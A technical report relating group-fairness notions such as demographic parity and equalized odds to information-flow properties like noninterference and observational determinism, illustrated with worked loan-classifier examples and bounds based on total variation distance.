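# Group fairness as a property of pairs of runs: what observational-determinism checks can certify about classifiers

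## Classifiers, protected attributes and properties of several runs

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of outcomes. Banks use classifiers to approve or refuse loans, and employers use them to decide which job applications a person will read. Some characteristics of an applicant, such as race, sex or age, are not supposed to affect these decisions. These characteristics are called protected attributes, and the field of algorithmic fairness studies whether and how a classifier's decisions depend on them.

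Computer security has a similar, older problem. A program that handles a secret, such as a password, also produces output that outsiders can see, and its designers want to be sure that the output reveals nothing about the secret. Research on secure information flow has defined this requirement and produced tools for proving that actual program code meets it. Teuber and Beckert (2023) compare the two problems in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*. If the protected attribute is treated as the secret and the decision as the visible output, a proof of secure information flow becomes a proof that the attribute cannot influence the decision. Determining whether such a proof also establishes that different groups of people are approved at the same rate requires exact definitions from both fields.

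### The classifier and its population

A classifier can be written as a function f(a, x), where a is the value of the protected attribute and x is everything else in the application, such as income, address and test score. A loan classifier outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The notation also covers the many classifiers that never read the protected attribute, because their output does not vary with a.

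A function f has an approval rate only relative to a population, meaning a probability distribution over the people it will classify. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe each person by the attribute a, the features x, which may be as complex as an image, and a true label y. The label is what the classifier tries to predict, for instance whether the applicant will repay. In the formulas below, a, x and y belong to a person picked at random from the population.

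Demographic parity is the condition that the output is statistically independent of the protected attribute:

Pr[ f(a, x) = d | a = g ] = Pr[ f(a, x) = d | a = g′ ] for every output d and all groups g and g′.

For a yes-or-no decision, demographic parity means that every group has the same approval rate. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call the condition statistical parity and give an equivalent definition, that the people who receive a given outcome have the same demographic make-up as the population. For example, if a tenth of all applicants are over sixty, a tenth of the successful applicants must be over sixty as well.

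Both research teams consider demographic parity inadequate as a complete account of fairness. A lender could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen unintentionally when the lender has little training data about one of the groups. They also object that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates.

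Their alternative, equalized odds, requires independence only among people with the same true label:

Pr[ f(a, x) = d | a = g, y = c ] = Pr[ f(a, x) = d | a = g′, y = c ] for every output d, every label c and all groups g and g′.

For a yes-or-no decision, this means that the groups must have the same true positive rate (the share of those who would repay who get a loan) and the same false positive rate (the share of those who would default who get one). Suppose 60 out of 100 people in one group would repay, and 20 out of 100 in another. A classifier that approves 45 of the 60 and 15 of the 20 has a true positive rate of three quarters in both groups. If it also approves 10 of the 40 people who would default in the first group and 20 of the 80 in the second, the false positive rate is one quarter in both. Equalized odds holds, but demographic parity fails because the first group gets 55 loans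 and the second gets 35. A weaker version, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

Both conditions are what Hardt and colleagues call oblivious, meaning they depend only on the joint distribution of output, attribute and label. With two groups, two labels and two outputs, eight numbers describe that distribution. An auditor who has those numbers can check both conditions without the classifier's code or the features x. The conditions from computer security depend instead on which input leads to which output.

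### Single runs and sets of runs

A run is one execution of a program. Security researchers record it as a trace, the sequence of states the program passes through. A classifier's trace needs only two states, the input (a, x) and the output. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as the set T of all traces it can produce.

Many rules about programs concern one run at a time. For example, we can check the rule "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file" on a single trace by looking for a file read followed by a network write, without knowing what the program does in other runs. A rule of this type is a trace property. Formally, it is a set P of acceptable traces, and a system whose set of traces is T satisfies it when T ⊆ P. For a loan classifier, "nobody with a score below 3 gets a loan" is a trace property.

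Other rules cannot be treated this way. Clarkson and Schneider compare two clauses that might appear in a service contract. The first requires the mean response time *in each execution* to stay below one second. This is a trace property, so a single slow execution violates it. The second requires the mean *over all executions* to stay below one second. Suppose a system has a hundred executions with one request each, of which ninety-nine take half a second and one takes ten seconds. The slow execution violates the first clause, but the system meets the second because the overall mean is about 0.6 seconds. Nobody could tell from the slow execution alone that the system meets the second clause, because whether that execution is acceptable depends on how fast the others were.

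Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for a condition on a whole set of runs. A trace property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty H is a set of *sets* of traces, one for each system the policy allows. A system with trace set T satisfies H when T ∈ H. Every trace property has an equivalent hyperproperty, which contains every system whose traces all satisfy the trace property. The bound on the overall mean is a hyperproperty with no equivalent trace property. Demographic parity, which compares rates across many runs, is also a hyperproperty.

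In this report, "fairness" always means fairness between groups of people. The verification literature also uses the word in a sense unrelated to discrimination. In the theory of concurrent programs, a fairness assumption excludes certain infinite runs from consideration. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) illustrates this with a program of two threads that share a variable y, which starts at 1. One thread sets y to 0, and the other repeatedly adds 1 to y as long as y is positive. Without a fairness assumption, there is a possible run in which the second thread goes on forever, the first never acts, and y never becomes 0. A fairness assumption rules out this run by requiring that any task that stays available from some point on eventually happens.

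### Noninterference and observational determinism

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave the classic formulation of the idea that a secret should make no difference to what an observer sees. It models a computer system as a machine that receives commands from several users and shows each user some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second can see. More precisely, the system satisfies noninterference if, for every sequence w of commands, each member of the second group sees the same output after w as after w with the first group's commands deleted.

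In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, the commands that create, write, modify or delete a certain file do not interfere with a particular user. If the file did not exist at the start, the system will always report to that user that it does not exist, even after somebody else has created it. Goguen and Meseguer kept the mathematics separate from the choice of policy. A community first has to decide what it needs to protect, then express that as a formal requirement, and then model its system. Only the last step, proving that the model meets the requirement, is purely mathematical.

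For programs that have inputs and outputs instead of users and commands, researchers label each input and output "high" (secret) or "low" (public). Noninterference then requires that changing only the high inputs never changes the low outputs. If the protected attribute is the high input, a classifier f satisfies noninterference when f(a, x) = f(a′, x) for all attribute values a and a′ and all features x.

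Goguen and Meseguer had deterministic machines in mind, on which the same inputs always produce the same result. Programs with several threads break that assumption, since a scheduler decides which thread moves next. Zdancewic and Myers (2003), in *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*, show what can go wrong. Let l be a public variable and h a secret one, each either true or false, and let three assignments run in parallel:

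l := true | l := false | l := h

Whatever the value of the secret h, the public variable l can end up true or false, so a condition that considers only which results are *possible* finds no leak. But if the scheduler usually runs the third assignment last, l usually ends up equal to h. An attacker who knows this can infer the secret from l more or less reliably.

To close this gap Zdancewic and Myers adopted a stricter requirement, which they credit to earlier proposals by John McLean and A. W. Roscoe. Observational determinism demands that the system look deterministic to anyone who sees only the low data. In the notation of Clarkson and Schneider, a set of traces T satisfies it when

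for all t and t′ in T: t[0] =L t′[0] ⟹ t ≈L t′.

The first state of a trace t, written t[0], holds the inputs. Two states are related by =L, and two whole traces by ≈L, when the low observer cannot tell them apart. Observational determinism requires that any two runs that look the same to this observer at the start continue to look the same. If a classifier is deterministic and the observer sees everything in a run except the attribute a, this condition reduces to f(a, x) = f(a′, x), so observational determinism and noninterference coincide.

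A program can violate the condition without copying the secret outright. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) gives two one-line violations. The first, l := h, copies the secret directly. The second sets l to 1 if h is 0 and to 0 otherwise, so l reveals whether the secret is zero even though h appears only in the test. The paper also contains a program that passes but may still leak. It counts h down to zero and outputs nothing, but it takes longer when h is large, so an observer who can time it learns something about h. The guarantee covers only what the model lets the observer see, which for a classifier is normally the decision and not the running time.

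### k-safety and self-composition

Two runs are enough to prove that a system violates observational determinism, provided they agree on the visible inputs and differ in the visible outputs. If a system can produce both, it violates the property no matter what other runs it can produce. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if every violation can be proved in this way with at most k finite runs. Observational determinism is a 2-safety hyperproperty. The ban on network writes after file reads is 1-safety, because a single run is enough to prove a violation. For larger values of k, they describe a system that splits a secret into k shares, any one of which is harmless by itself. The rule that the system's executions must never together output all k shares is k-safety, and proving a violation may take k separate runs. The bound on the overall mean response time is not k-safety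 for any k, because however many slow runs a tester has collected, enough fast runs elsewhere could still bring the mean down.

The practical value of k-safety lies in a trick that reduces a condition on several runs to a condition on one. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011), in *Secure information flow by self-composition*, join a program to a copy of itself in which every variable has a new name. Consider a loan program of three lines, in which group is the protected attribute and score is visible:

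```
bonus   := if group = 1 then 2 else 0
total   := score + bonus
approve := total > 5
```

The copy puts a prime on each variable, and runs after the original:

```
bonus'   := if group' = 1 then 2 else 0
total'   := score' + bonus'
approve' := total' > 5
```

The six lines together form one ordinary program. The check is whether approve = approve′ must hold at the end whenever score = score′ at the start, with no restriction on group and group′. This is a question about single runs of the longer program, which standard verification tools can handle. The check fails here because with group = 1, group′ = 0 and both scores equal to 4, the totals are 6 and 4, so the first applicant gets the loan and the second does not. This one run contains the full counterexample, two applicants from different groups with the same score and different decisions.

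If we change the last line to approve := total − bonus > 5 in both the program and its copy, the program still reads the group and computes a bonus. But total − bonus is the score, which is equal in both copies, so approve = approve′ for every possible input. A verifier can establish this by algebra, without trying every input.

Clarkson and Schneider extended self-composition from two runs to any fixed number k. For a system S, let Sᵏ be the system whose traces each consist of k traces of S side by side. They proved that for every k-safety hyperproperty of S there is a 1-safety property of Sᵏ that holds exactly when S satisfies the hyperproperty. One can then verify Sᵏ with the usual method for single runs, which is to find an invariant that every step of the program preserves. Any test or proof that compares a classifier's outputs on pairs of inputs is a two-run check, and self-composition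 is one way to carry out such a check on program code.

### Two groups, two districts and three rules

A population small enough to count by hand makes it possible to compare these conditions. Two groups, A and B, have 100 loan applicants each. The applicants live in two districts:

| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Group B | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Every applicant has a credit score from 1 to 10. Each score belongs to ten members of A and ten members of B, so knowing an applicant's score doesn't help in guessing their group. Scores are also unrelated to district. Among the ten members of A with a score of 7, for example, eight live in the north and two in the south; among the ten members of B with that score, two live in the north and eight in the south. Group membership is the protected attribute a, and the features x are district and score. District is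 a proxy, an unprotected feature that carries information about the protected one, because four out of five applicants in the north belong to A.

Three rules compete for the job of deciding who gets a loan.

- Rule 1 approves everyone who lives in the north and refuses everyone else.
- Rule 2 approves members of A with scores above 5, and members of B with scores of 5 or below.
- Rule 3 ignores the application and tosses a fair coin for each applicant.

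Rules 1 and 2 are already functions f(a, x). Rule 3 is not, because the same applicant may be approved on one toss and refused on another, but there is more than one way to fit it into the framework. Dwork and colleagues let a classifier assign each person a probability distribution over outcomes, so Rule 3 gives every applicant a probability of one half for approval and one half for refusal. Teuber and Beckert keep the classifier deterministic and add the result of the toss to its unprotected input x, alongside district and score. One can also leave the coin out of the recorded input, as one would with a thread scheduler. Each applicant then has two possible runs that begin in the same state and end in different decisions.

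## "The protected attribute makes no difference" as a condition on two runs

In the translation by Teuber and Beckert, only the protected attribute is hidden, so noninterference for a classifier reads

f(a, x) = f(b, x) for all attribute values a and b and all features x.

A violation is a pair of inputs with the same features, different attribute values and different decisions. The population of two groups and two districts has twenty combinations of district and score, so a complete check compares twenty pairs. Rule 1 passes because both inputs in each pair have the same district. Rule 2 fails on all twenty pairs. For example, a northern applicant with a score of 7 gets the loan as a member of A but not as a member of B, and the reverse is true for a score of 3.

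In fairness research, disparate treatment means that a decision procedure handles people differently because of the protected attribute, and disparate impact means that results differ between groups. The two-run condition rules out disparate treatment but not disparate impact, because a classifier can still respond to proxies such as district.

The condition covers every possible combination of features x, including combinations that no applicant has, so it doesn't depend on the population of applicants. A proof therefore stays valid when different people start to apply. But a single violating pair fails a classifier, even if nobody with those features will ever ask for a loan.

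### Reading the attribute without being influenced by it

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to withhold the attribute, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. But a program can also compute with the attribute and still satisfy the condition, like the loan program that adds a bonus for one group and subtracts it before deciding. This matters because many programs need the attribute for some other purpose.

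Teuber and Beckert give the real example of software that calculates German wage tax, which employers have to deduct from salaries. If the software makes a mistake, an employee may wait more than a year for part of their pay, or never receive it. The government publishes the calculation as 26 pages of flowcharts and as a Java program of about 1,500 lines with 35 inputs. One input is the employee's religious affiliation, because the program also computes Germany's church tax. The program keeps all its data in global variables and reuses many of them for intermediate results, so a programming error could let religion affect the wage tax too.

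Trying every combination of inputs is infeasible. Twenty-one of the inputs can be arbitrary integers, and even ten values each would give 10²¹ combinations. Teuber and Beckert instead ran Joana, a tool that analyses information flow in Java programs, on the versions for 2015 to 2023. The fully automatic analysis showed that religious affiliation does not influence the wage tax. Such a proof has to leave the church tax out of the visible output, since that tax is supposed to depend on religion.

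Teuber and Beckert later withdrew a different claim in the same paper, about programs with permitted exceptions, after Marco Favier found a counterexample, but this does not affect the wage-tax result. Teuber and Beckert also warn that a software engineer might use a proof of noninterference as a seal of approval without understanding what it assumes, so they recommend publishing the assumptions with the proof. The tax program is ordinary code with explicit rules, while trained neural networks need other tools, such as solvers built for them.

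### Allowing small differences

Exact equality is a demanding standard. Many classifiers first compute a score s(a, x), such as an estimated probability of repayment, and then compare it with a cut-off. Any weight on the attribute that changes the score at all, however slightly, violates the exact condition. The tolerant version allows a difference of up to ε:

|s(a, x) − s(b, x)| ≤ ε for all a, b and x.

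This is still a condition on two runs, because one pair whose scores differ by more than ε proves a violation. But it does not guarantee equal decisions. Suppose a lender multiplies the credit score by 0.05, adds 0.01 for members of A, and approves every total above 0.355. The lender meets the tolerant condition with ε = 0.01. An applicant with a credit score of 7 has a total of 0.36 in group A and 0.35 in group B, and so would get the loan only as a member of A. To guarantee equal decisions, one would also have to show that no total falls within ε of the cut-off.

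Computer security also needs tolerance, but for a different reason. A password checker has to reveal whether a guess is right, so it violates strict noninterference even when it works correctly. Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, therefore propose a logic that can replace "for all runs" with a maximum or an average over runs, which a verifier then compares with a threshold λ. One of their examples is a smartcard whose power consumption depends on its secret key. They fix the attacker's input, average the difference in power consumption over the possible keys, and take the worst case over inputs.

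We could replace the power consumption with the score and the key with the group, but we shouldn't average over groups. If only one in a hundred applicants with certain features belongs to group B, a large difference in that group's scores barely changes the average. Teuber and Beckert found a similar flaw in a standard security measure, the probability that an attacker who sees the output guesses the secret correctly. If 98% of people belong to one group, the attacker's best guess is that group for almost any output. A program could refuse everyone in the minority without changing the measure.

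Their own measure, fairness spread, avoids this by taking the largest gap between any two groups. For a yes-or-no decision it is

S = Σₓ Pr[x] · maxₐ,ᵦ ( Pr[approve | a, x] − Pr[approve | b, x] ),

where a and b in the maximum range over the groups. The basic definition assumes that the features are independent of the attribute. Teuber and Beckert applied it to a program that sorts applicants into ten age groups with credit scores from 1 to 10. Younger applicants need a score of 6 for a loan and older ones a score of 8, so age matters only at scores of 6 and 7. With all scores equally common, S is 0.2. If 30% of people have one of those two scores, S rises to 0.3. The sizes of the age groups have no effect on it. Unlike the condition with ε, fairness spread needs to know how common each combination of features is, so two runs are no longer enough to compute it.

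### Noninterference as the absence of a causal effect

We naturally read "the attribute makes no difference" as a causal statement, and Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) proved in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* that this reading is correct. They use Judea Pearl's account of causation, in which a model has one equation for each variable that depends on others, and an intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value. X has an effect on Y, with Z fixed at z, if two values of X produce different probability distributions for Y when we intervene to set X and Z.

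For a classifier, the relevant equation is decision := f(a, x). We set the features to some x, set the attribute first to a and then to b, and see whether the decision changes. The theorem, which covers more complicated systems, states that a system has interference exactly when, for some fixed sequence of visible inputs, the hidden inputs affect the visible outputs.

The proof assumes that the system is a machine with finitely many states. At each step it receives a hidden and a visible input and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state and those inputs. Its output depends only on its state. Tschantz and colleagues turn this machine into a causal model with equations for the inputs, states and outputs at every step. They show that intervening to set the model's inputs gives the same output distribution as feeding those inputs to the machine. Interference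 and causal effect therefore both mean that two hidden input sequences, combined with the same visible inputs, lead to different distributions of visible outputs.

The cause in this theorem is the value the system receives. In a loan application, the intervention changes the entry for race on the form and leaves the income, address and score unchanged. It does not show what the applicant's income or address would have been had the applicant belonged to another race. Answering that question requires a causal model of society as well as of the program.

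Whether a system has interference also depends on where its boundary is drawn. Google alone might have none, but it might pass a user's data to an advertiser who then changes which ads it asks Google to show. An experimenter who sees only the ads would find an effect. Tschantz and colleagues therefore treat Google and its advertisers as one system, and an effect in such an experiment shows interference somewhere in that system.

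### Testing a system from outside

The wage-tax proof was possible because the German government publishes the code. Tschantz and colleagues study the opposite situation, in which an outside analyst wants to know how a website uses information about its visitors but has no access to the program or its internal states. The analyst can choose some of the inputs and see some of the outputs, but has only limited knowledge and control of the program's surroundings.

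They proved two impossibility theorems for this setting:

- Any analysis that ever reports interference will also report it for some system that has none.
- Any analysis that ever reports noninterference will also report it for some system that has interference, provided there are at least two possible hidden inputs and two possible visible outputs.

For the first theorem, suppose the analysis reports interference after a certain sequence of outputs. Another system could produce that same sequence whatever the input. That system has no interference, but the analysis would report it anyway because the outputs are the same. For the second, given a system that passed the analysis, we can build another that behaves identically on the inputs the analyst tried but would have produced a different visible output if the first hidden input had been different. The analyst never tried that input, so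 they cannot tell the two systems apart.

Both theorems hold for deterministic systems, and even for an analyst who can see every input and output, but they depend on the analyst being unable to reset the system. Without a reset, there is only one sequence of interactions, and the first query may change the system before the second reaches it. This is a realistic worry. In one experiment, Tschantz and colleagues had one browser repeatedly visit popular websites for women and another visit popular websites for men. Google's settings page assigned a gender to each browser only after about thirty hours.

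Many loan classifiers are easier to test. If an auditor knows that a classifier is deterministic and keeps no memory between applications, two queries that differ only in the protected attribute and produce different decisions prove interference, and the first theorem does not apply. Proving noninterference by queries alone still requires trying every pair, because any untried pair could be a violation. This is feasible for twenty pairs but not for 10²¹ combinations.

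For systems that cannot be reset, Tschantz and colleagues replaced certainty with statistics. The analyst creates many separate users, for example browsers with their own cookies, and assigns each one at random to receive or not receive some treatment. If the treatment has no effect, it should not matter which browsers received it. A permutation test measures how surprising the observed difference would be in that case. The analyst chooses a number s that measures the difference between the two sets of browsers, and calculates

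p = (number of rearrangements in which s is at least as large as observed) / (number of all rearrangements).

Each rearrangement reassigns the observed results to the two sets. A small p is evidence of interference.

In one experiment, five of ten browsers visited websites about cars while the other five waited. All ten then collected ads from the website of the *Times of India*. The analysts computed s by subtracting the number of car-related ads in the waiting browsers from the number in the browsers that had visited car websites. There are 252 ways to split ten browsers into two sets of five, so the smallest possible p is 1/252, or about 0.004. In twenty repetitions, p was below 0.05 eighteen times and at its minimum thirteen times.

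The choice of test makes a large difference. The common χ² test was significant in all twenty repetitions. But when Tschantz and colleagues repeated the experiment without sending any browser to the car websites, the χ² test was still significant in twelve of twenty repetitions, while the permutation test was significant in only one of the twenty. The χ² test assumes that the browsers are independent, but they were not, since a browser running alone received a wider variety of ads than one running beside seven others. Permutation tests do not need this assumption, but they need enough browsers. With three browsers there are only six rearrangements, so p cannot fall below about 0.17.

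Tschantz and colleagues also reanalysed earlier research, including a study by Latanya Sweeney that concerned race directly. Sweeney searched for first names and found that characteristically black names produced more ads from one company containing the word "arrest" than characteristically white names did. The treatment was the name in the search box, so the result is evidence that the name affects the ads. Tschantz and colleagues had reservations about Sweeney's use of the χ² test and about the lack of a description of how she allocated names to searches, which leaves open whether the allocation was random.

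Such experiments can provide strong evidence of interference but cannot certify its absence, because a permutation test assumes there is no interference and can only provide evidence against that assumption. A large p may mean that the experiment was too small or that s measured the wrong thing. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that to establish noninterference, one would have to build a theory of how the system works and prove noninterference within that theory.

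### Coin tosses

If the recorded input omits the coin, Rule 3 violates observational determinism, because the same applicant can be approved in one run and refused in another. The protected attribute is the same in both runs, so it cannot cause the difference. The condition forbids all visible randomness, including randomness unrelated to the secret.

The problem is familiar from programs with several threads. Huisman and Ngo, in *Scheduler-Specific Confidentiality for Multi-Threaded Programs and Its Logic-Based Verification*, compare several definitions of observational determinism and find that they reject harmless programs or accept leaky ones. In one harmless example, one thread sets a public variable to 3 and a second thread sets another public variable to 4. The program contains no secret, but a strict definition rejects it because either assignment may come first. Clarkson and Schneider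 consider it reasonable to let a scheduler behave nondeterministically if secret information cannot influence it, a requirement that a fair coin also meets.

Rule 3 passes if we record the coin toss as part of the input, as Teuber and Beckert do. The classifier is then a deterministic function f(a, x, c), where c is the result of the toss, and the condition requires f(a, x, c) = f(b, x, c). Rule 3 meets this requirement because heads means approval for everyone. A variant that approves members of A on heads and members of B on tails fails because the decision for any given toss depends on the group, even though everybody still has a probability of one half of being approved.

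Probabilistic noninterference accepts both rules. It compares probabilities instead of individual decisions:

Pr[ f(a, x) = d ] = Pr[ f(b, x) = d ] for all a, b and x and every decision d.

The applicant's features are held fixed, so the probability comes only from the classifier's randomness. For a deterministic classifier, every probability is 0 or 1, and the condition reduces to ordinary noninterference. Ahmadian and Torfah express the condition as a worst-case difference between two output probabilities, which is zero when the condition holds. Requiring this difference to stay below a threshold gives a tolerant version for randomized classifiers.

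This repair makes checking harder. A pair of runs with one approval and one refusal no longer proves anything, because a fair coin produces such a pair half the time. If the classifier reports its probabilities, an auditor can still compare two of them directly. Otherwise the auditor has to estimate them from repeated runs. Hoeffding's inequality, which Ahmadian and Torfah use to analyse averages over runs, shows that about 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate one approval probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The auditor needs such an estimate for each combination of group and features.

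Allowing several outcomes without fixing their probabilities is also risky. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that, like the three parallel assignments of Zdancewic and Myers, may output 0, 1 or a secret bit h, so its possible outputs are the same whatever h is. Software developers often refine a loose specification like this by ruling out some of the permitted runs until a concrete program remains. One refinement of this system always outputs h. Each of its runs was possible in the original system, but it reveals the secret completely.

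The equivalent for loans would be a policy that lets a loan officer approve or refuse any application. The possible decisions are the same for both groups, but an officer who approves every member of A and refuses every member of B still follows the policy.

Huisman and Ngo show how an attacker could exploit the same weakness by choosing the scheduler. In one of their programs, one thread sets a public variable to 1, first waiting if the secret is positive, and another sets it to 0. Under a scheduler that may pick any order, both final values are possible whatever the secret is. If the threads instead take fixed-length turns shorter than the wait, a positive secret always leads to a final value of 1, so a final value of 0 reveals that the secret is not positive.

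Observational determinism does not have this weakness. If no pair of runs violates it, removing some of the runs cannot create a violating pair. Probabilistic noninterference, however, may no longer hold if someone later replaces the coin. Suppose the lender using the variant rule starts tossing once each morning for all of that day's applications. On a day of heads, every member of A gets a loan and no member of B does. Under Rule 3, a single morning toss would approve or refuse everyone alike. The condition with the recorded coin distinguishes the two rules even before the lender changes the toss, because it requires equal treatment for each result. A classifier that meets this condition can use any source of randomness that does not depend on the applicant's group.

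## Whether ignoring the attribute gives the groups equal outcomes

Noninterference guarantees demographic parity if the population meets one further condition, as Teuber and Beckert proved. Their Lemma 1 has two premises:

- The classifier satisfies noninterference, so f(g, x) = f(g′, x) for all groups g and g′ and all features x.
- In the population, the protected attribute is statistically independent of the features, so Pr[x | a = g] = Pr[x] for every group g.

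The conclusion is that every group receives each output d at the same rate. The proof adds up the people who receive d, one combination of features at a time. In the formulas, 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if false.

```
Pr[f(a, x) = d | a = g]
  = Σx 1{f(g, x) = d}  · Pr[x | a = g]     (split group g by features)
  = Σx 1{f(g, x) = d}  · Pr[x]             (independence)
  = Σx 1{f(g′, x) = d} · Pr[x]             (noninterference)
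  = Σx 1{f(g′, x) = d} · Pr[x | a = g′]    (independence)
  = Pr[f(a, x) = d | a = g′]               (reassemble group g′)
```

The proof uses independence twice, to replace the feature distribution of one group with that of the whole population and back again. Teuber and Beckert's printed proof starts from Pr[f(g, x) = d], which already omits the condition a = g, so the first use of independence comes before the first line. This doesn't invalidate Lemma 1, but the same unexamined step led them to an error in another lemma.

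Suppose a lender in the population of two districts sees only credit scores and approves everyone who scores above 5. Scores are independent of group, so both premises hold, and the lender approves 50 of the 100 applicants in each group.

The second premise requires that all the features taken together be independent of the group. Features that are each independent of the group can still reveal it in combination. Suppose an application form has two yes-or-no questions, and half of each group answers yes to each question. Members of A always give the same answer to both, while members of B always give different answers. An applicant's group can't be inferred from either answer alone, but it can be from both. A rule that approves applicants with matching answers would approve everyone in A and nobody in B.

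### When the features carry information about the group

Rule 1 satisfies the first premise but fails the second because district depends on group. It approves 80 of the 100 members of A and 20 of the 100 members of B, a gap of 60 percentage points.

How large can the gap become? A deterministic classifier with noninterference decides on the basis of x alone, so it approves some set S of feature combinations and refuses all others. The gap between the groups is the difference between two shares, Pr[S | A] − Pr[S | B]. This difference is largest when S contains every combination that is more common in A than in B, and none that is more common in B. It then equals the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions:

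TV = ½ Σₓ | Pr[x | A] − Pr[x | B] |.

The sum counts both the combinations that are more common in A and those that are more common in B. The two excesses are equal, which explains the factor ½. Exchanging the groups gives the same maximum, so every classifier with noninterference satisfies

| Pr[approve | A] − Pr[approve | B] | ≤ TV.

In the population of two districts, each of the ten northern combinations of district and score contains 8% of A and 2% of B. The percentages are reversed for the ten southern combinations. The two percentages differ by 0.06 in all twenty combinations, so the distance is half of 1.2, or 0.6. Rule 1 reaches the bound because it approves exactly the northern combinations.

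The bound also holds for a randomized classifier that satisfies probabilistic noninterference, because approving people with a probability between 0 and 1 cannot produce a larger gap than the best choice of S. As *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out, the total variation distance for a yes-or-no variable is the difference between the two groups' rates. The inequality therefore means that the two groups' decisions cannot be further apart in total variation distance than their features are.

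If the distance is zero, the features are independent of the group and the bound reduces to Lemma 1. If it is greater than zero, the classifier that approves exactly the feature combinations that are more common in A satisfies noninterference but violates parity. Independence is therefore the weakest condition on the population that guarantees parity for every classifier that satisfies noninterference.

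A classifier may have a gap much smaller than the bound. In the same population, the lender who looks only at scores has a gap of zero, while Rule 1 has a gap of 60 points. Both pass the two-run check, so an auditor cannot use the check to determine which of them is in use.

### Guessing the group from the features

The total variation distance also determines how well anyone could guess an applicant's group from the rest of the application. Consider a guesser who names A for every combination of features in S and B for all others. The balanced accuracy of this guesser is the average of two shares, the share of A and the share of B that the guesser identifies correctly:

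½ ( Pr[S | A] + 1 − Pr[S | B] ) = ½ ( 1 + Pr[S | A] − Pr[S | B] ).

Because balanced accuracy averages over the groups, a guesser can't score well by always naming the larger one. The best guesser chooses S to maximize the difference on the right, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) proves the equivalent result that the lowest balanced error rate is (1 − TV)/2. In the population of two districts, guessing A for northerners and B for southerners is correct for 80% of each group, and no guesser has a higher balanced accuracy.

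| Best balanced accuracy in guessing the group | Largest gap in approval rates that noninterference allows |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 20 points |
| 80% | 60 points |
| 95% | 90 points |
| 99% | 98 points |

If a guesser can identify the group from the features with 95% balanced accuracy, a proof of noninterference cannot guarantee a gap in approval rates smaller than 90 points. A lender could produce that gap by approving only the applicants whom the guesser assigns to A.

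An auditor can use this relationship to show that the distance is large, but not that it is small. If a guesser reaches 95% balanced accuracy, the distance must be at least 0.9. If a guesser reaches only 55%, the distance could still be large, because a better guesser might exist.

Many audits compare approval rates by division instead of subtraction. Del Barrio and colleagues therefore also derived a bound on the ratio. If the less successful group has approval rate r, its rate divided by the other group's is at least

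1 / (1 + TV/r).

With a distance of 0.1 and an approval rate of 50%, the ratio is at least 0.83. With the same distance and an approval rate of 5%, it could be as low as 0.33. A small distance therefore doesn't guarantee a high ratio when a lender approves few people. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) contains a related warning about guessing the group from the decisions. For example, if a lender approves 2% of A and nobody in B, the best balanced accuracy a guesser can achieve is 51%, barely better than chance, but the ratio of approval rates is zero.

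### Why rich inputs make the guarantee weak

The distance tends to be large when an application contains many features. Adding a feature never reduces it, because a guesser can ignore that feature, and several weak clues together can identify the group more accurately than any one of them. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is "yes" for 60% of A and 40% of B, which allows a balanced accuracy of 60%. With 25 such features, independent within each group, a guesser who picks A when most are "yes" and B otherwise reaches about 85%. With 101 features, the guesser reaches about 98%, and the distance is about 0.96.

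Real features overlap, so accuracy usually grows more slowly than in this calculation. But a photograph or a browsing history contains far more than a hundred clues. Dwork and colleagues write that months or years of online activity may contain a person's group membership "holographically", meaning spread across the whole record. They mention a study of Facebook users that found a threshold for predicting whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends. Deleting his stated preference from his own profile would almost certainly not hide it.

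Dwork and colleagues call such duplicates of the protected attribute redundant encodings. An encoding can affect decisions without anyone knowing it exists. It can also be used deliberately, as in redlining, the practice of denying financial services to certain neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of color. Rule 1 has the same structure.

Del Barrio and colleagues consider repair, which means changing the data until the second premise holds. In the population of two districts, a data processor could record 30 of the 80 northern members of A as southerners and 30 of the 80 southern members of B as northerners, taking three people from each score in each group. Each group would then have 50 recorded northerners, evenly spread over the scores, and any classifier that used only the repaired data would satisfy parity. Rule 1, for example, would approve 50 people in each group.

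However, the processor has to read each applicant's group to make this change. Some northern members of A now lose their loans, while no northern member of B does. The classifier satisfies noninterference on the repaired data, but the processor and classifier together violate it on the original data. Teuber and Beckert instead recover independence by adding a causal model of how group membership affects the features.

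### Equal rates with opposite decisions

Demographic parity does not imply noninterference either. Rule 2, which reverses the score requirement for members of B, approves 50 of the 100 people in each group, so parity holds exactly. But the rule fails the two-run check on every pair.

Teuber and Beckert give a similar example, in which a lender grants only small loans to one gender and only large loans to the other. If loan amounts from 1 to 10 are equally common and the dividing line is 5, both genders have the same approval rate, so an auditor who compared only approval rates would see nothing wrong. Yet fairness spread, their measure of unequal treatment, is highest at this dividing line.

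Rule 2 can also do lasting damage. It gives loans to the members of B with the lowest scores, who would presumably default more often. Dwork and colleagues call this danger a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm selects unqualified members of a group and their poor record then seems to justify future discrimination against the group. They note that a firm can cause the same harm without malice by choosing members of the group at random.

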